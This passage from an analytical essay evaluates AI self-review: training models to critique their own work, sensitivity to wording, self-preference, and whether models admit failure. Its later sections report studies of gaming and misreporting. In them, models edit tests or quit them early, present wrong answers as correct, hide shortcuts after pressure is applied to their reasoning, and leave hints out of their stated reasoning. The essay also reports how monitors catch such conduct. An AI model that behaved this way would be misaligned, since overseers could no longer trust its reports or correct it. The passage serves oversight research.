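It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reviewing. On AIME 2024, the trained 32B model scored 77.7 percent on its first drafts, so 5.6 points of its 7.7-point gain came before any review. Learning to criticise seems to have made it better at solving problems. The 7B model is stronger evidence for self-review, since its score rose from 57.3 percent on first drafts to 62.7 percent after one round of review and 66.4 percent after three.

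The GPQA results need more caution. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the original 7B model, which scored 20.7 percent, must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training may have raised its score partly by teaching it to finish its answers. For the 32B model, Double-Checker added 15.8 points, but simply thinking again added 13.1.

Xu and colleagues didn't compare their method with a vote, but their token counts suggest that it would do well against one. On AIME 2024, the 7B model generated about 13,500 tokens for its first draft and 24,900 in total after three rounds, which is fewer than two fresh drafts would take. A vote between two answers is no more accurate on average than a single answer, because every disagreement has to be settled at random. Few of the untrained reviews in earlier sections used so few tokens.

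No other team seems to have repeated the experiment, but several have tried related methods, some of which don't need a larger teacher. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), the model writes its own training critiques, and the researchers keep only examples that pass a check against the known answers. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards a model for reaching the correct verdict on a solution instead of having it imitate someone else's critique. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trains solving and refining together. All of these methods train on problems with known answers. This may be why they can avoid the "always-yes collapse" that Dash and colleagues saw when a model learned from its own marks, but it also makes them hard to apply to questions such as whether a shop's new layout hurt its sales.

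### Sensitivity to wording

If a trial finds that the premortem helps people, the result should hold when the instructions are paraphrased, whereas a trial on a model may show little more than the effect of one particular sentence in the prompt.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as if it were an earlier date. A model describing Twitter as of May 2015, for example, should leave out Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022. Models revealed less information from after the date when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". They also did better when the instruction came before the question rather than after it.

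The two phrasings don't mean quite the same thing, since the second could be read as a request to play a role. The effect of the instruction's position is harder to excuse, because the words were identical. People also find it hard to set aside what they know, as research on hindsight bias shows, but most would understand the instruction equally well whether it came before or after a question.

A technique that fails with one wording might succeed with another, and a success might disappear when someone tidies up the prompt. This weakens both the good and the bad results for prompts in earlier sections. A developer should try several versions of a protocol before drawing conclusions about the method behind it.

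Training may again do more than a better prompt. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether answers broke the date limit and explain why. They turned each question about an event into 12 training examples by varying the date, the phrasing and the position of the instruction. After two Qwen2.5 models were trained on these critiques, average leakage fell by 42 percentage points for the 7B model and 38 for the 14B model. As with the 32B model in Double-Checker, their first answers improved without a separate review. But the test questions used the same kinds of variation as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle unfamiliar wording.

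### Favouring its own text

People defend their drafts because they have put work into them and have reputations to protect. A model has neither reason, but it may still show self-preference, rating its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which used GPT-4o to mark other models' reasoning, lists the writer's identity among the known sources of bias, along with a text's position and length.

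When models review their own work, though, sharing the author's errors seems to matter more than being the author. When Tsui took mistakes that models had failed to correct and presented them as someone else's, the models still caught few of them. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own. In Reitich's work, a model's apparent preference for its original answers was mostly a preference for the first item in a list.

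If that is right, hiding who wrote a draft should help a proud analyst more than it helps a model. A model needs a reviewer that makes different mistakes from its own. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments had a model choose between its own text and another of equal quality.

### Models that already check themselves

Models trained to reason at length often write "wait" or "let me check" before they answer, but much of this checking doesn't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) analysed what eight models wrote after reaching their first candidate answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90 percent of their reflections kept that answer, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, where there would have been more errors to find.

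Some of this is expected, since a reviewer should confirm an answer that is already right. Two percent of reflections can also add up when a model reflects several times on each problem. Even so, most of these models' accuracy comes from the first attempt.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied moments when a model abandons one approach for another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way, and collected more than a million samples of the models' reasoning. Using GPT-4o, they identified a change of approach in 6.3 percent of the samples. The smallest model answered correctly 2.6 percent of the time when it changed approach and 16.4 percent of the time when it didn't.

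That comparison greatly exaggerates the gap. The published counts imply that about 83 percent of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed course or not. In the more informative mathematics results, 14.4 percent of answers with a change of approach were right, compared with 32.7 percent of the others. Comparing answers to the same problem reduced this difference from 18.3 points to about 8, so more than half of it arose because models changed course more often on hard problems.

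A model may change course because its attempt is already going badly, so the remaining 8 points still don't show that changing course does harm. The study is better evidence that these moments aren't a dependable sign of insight. It relied on explicit phrases such as "wait", so it would have missed any changes of approach that weren't marked by such a phrase.

Prompting the same small model to reconsider worked better than leaving it to do so on its own. When the researchers ran each mathematics problem a second time and added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 correct answers wrong. Gains were larger when the model had been uncertain of its words in the first pass.

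Those totals mean that the review corrected 23 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 23 percent of the right ones. It helped only because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same two rates, it would have lowered the accuracy of any model that started above about 50 percent. On crosswords, the review spoiled 62 percent of the right answers, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. The experiment also did not test a second attempt without the extra sentence, which told the model both to reconsider and to think step by step.

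For models that reason at length, a general request to check their work should add little, because their own checks have already missed the errors that remain. The results for such models in earlier sections mostly support this. The exception is the 32B model's large gain on GPQA from thinking again, though it started from an unusually low score. A review is more likely to help if it gives the model something its reasoning lacked, such as a test result or a specific requirement it had overlooked.

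### Whether the critique describes the reasoning

A written critique is useful for oversight only if it reflects what led to the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

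A self-review could mislead in the same way. If a model kept an answer because the user seemed to favour it, the critique might still list three plausible reasons for keeping it. People do something similar. Nine of the 25 British ACH users reached a verdict that didn't match their own matrix. But their supervisor could compare the verdict with the matrix, whereas a model can easily write a critique that is consistent with the wrong answer.

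Changing something and checking whether the answer changes is a better test than reading the model's explanation. For example, a developer can find out whether an objection affected the revision by deleting the objection and running the revision again.

Incomplete reasoning can still be valuable. In 2025 OpenAI research, which Naru News also describes, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 percent of the cases in which the model cheated by quitting a set of tests early. A monitor that could also read the model's reasoning caught 95 percent. The model wrote the incriminating passages as part of its working, without setting out to review itself.

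### Admitting failure

A protocol that ends with "state whether you succeeded" relies on the model to report a failure it has found. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, show that whether it does so can depend on incidental details of its training. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The models first learned from examples that included admissions of failure. The next stage of training rewarded correct answers, and admitting a failure did not affect the reward.

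The researchers repeated this second stage 20 times with one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The trained versions were similarly good at the game, solving 34 to 49 percent of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26 to 90 percent of their failures. In the rest, they either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as correct. Wrong answers presented as correct made up 9 to 28 percent of all failures.

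Tiny differences in training were enough to produce very different admission rates. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer split each batch of training data, which affects how it rounds its sums. Admission rates ranged from 19 to 85 percent across six runs. In another, they started ten runs from the same saved point halfway through training and varied only the later random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent.

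The models had learned to put a paragraph break before reporting a failure, and inserting that break also made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make admissions more consistent. This looks more like a formatting habit than a considered decision to admit failure.

People also vary in how readily they admit mistakes, but an agency doesn't replace all its analysts at once. Updating a model replaces every copy of the reviewer, and the new version may differ greatly in how readily it reports its mistakes, even if its benchmark scores are the same. The developer should therefore measure this again after each update.

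An explicit rule can make behaviour much more stable. When models saw the phrase "Thanks for the question" in training with no rule about when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, models in 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. This suggests developers could make reports of failure more dependable by training for them directly, at least where a program can check whether the answer failed.

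The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. The researchers also could not tell whether a model that reported no error had missed its error or had detected it and not reported it.

### When training hides the evidence

Feng and colleagues partly remedied the problem by penalising a model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers. Across 19 pairs of runs with a 7B model, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 percent of failures, and silent endings fell from 21 to 2 percent. With the 1.5B model, the penalty made admissions more consistent but reduced accuracy somewhat.

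A penalty of the same general kind had a worse effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, where models learned to cheat on their tasks while their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve them. The two results may be compatible. When training holds a model close to its starting point, a model that starts out admitting failure will tend to keep doing so, and one that starts out writing honest-sounding reasoning may keep writing it even after it has learned to cheat.

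Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied training pressure directly to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

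If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the omissions.

Developers who train models to criticise themselves face a similar risk. If they penalise a draft whenever its critique reports a fault, the model can learn to leave faults out of its critiques. Rewarding a verdict for matching the known answer encourages the model to find real faults.

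### Honest mistakes and concealment

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It might misread a requirement and deliver a program that does the wrong thing. Or it might edit the tests so that its program passes, and leave that out of its report. This concealment need not involve a plan to deceive, since training may have stopped the model from making such admissions.

A self-administered protocol has a reasonable chance of catching the misread requirement, because the item "Does the program do everything the user asked?" sends the model back to the request, where the evidence is. For the edited tests, the matching item would be "Did you change any tests?", and the answer is useful only if the model reports what it did. A program that compares the test files before and after the model's work doesn't depend on that report.

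The difference affects how reassuring a clean review should be. Suppose 10 percent of programs contain a misread requirement, and a review flags 60 percent of those along with 10 percent of sound programs. If the review flags nothing, the chance of a misread requirement falls from 10 percent to just under 5 percent. Suppose instead that 10 percent of programs passed because the model edited the tests, and that the review flags these no more often than sound programs. The chance that a program passed this way is then still 10 percent after a clean review, however many questions the protocol contains.

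People can also fill in a form dishonestly, which is one reason agencies use outside reviewers. Outside reviewers can check models too, if they have something to inspect, such as the files the model changed and reasoning it has not been trained to make look good.

Concealed shortcuts may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Rarer shortcuts would reduce the harm a self-review can miss but make the review harder to test. If a model takes a shortcut once in a thousand tasks, a developer needs about 10,000 tasks to collect ten cases and see how many the model reports.
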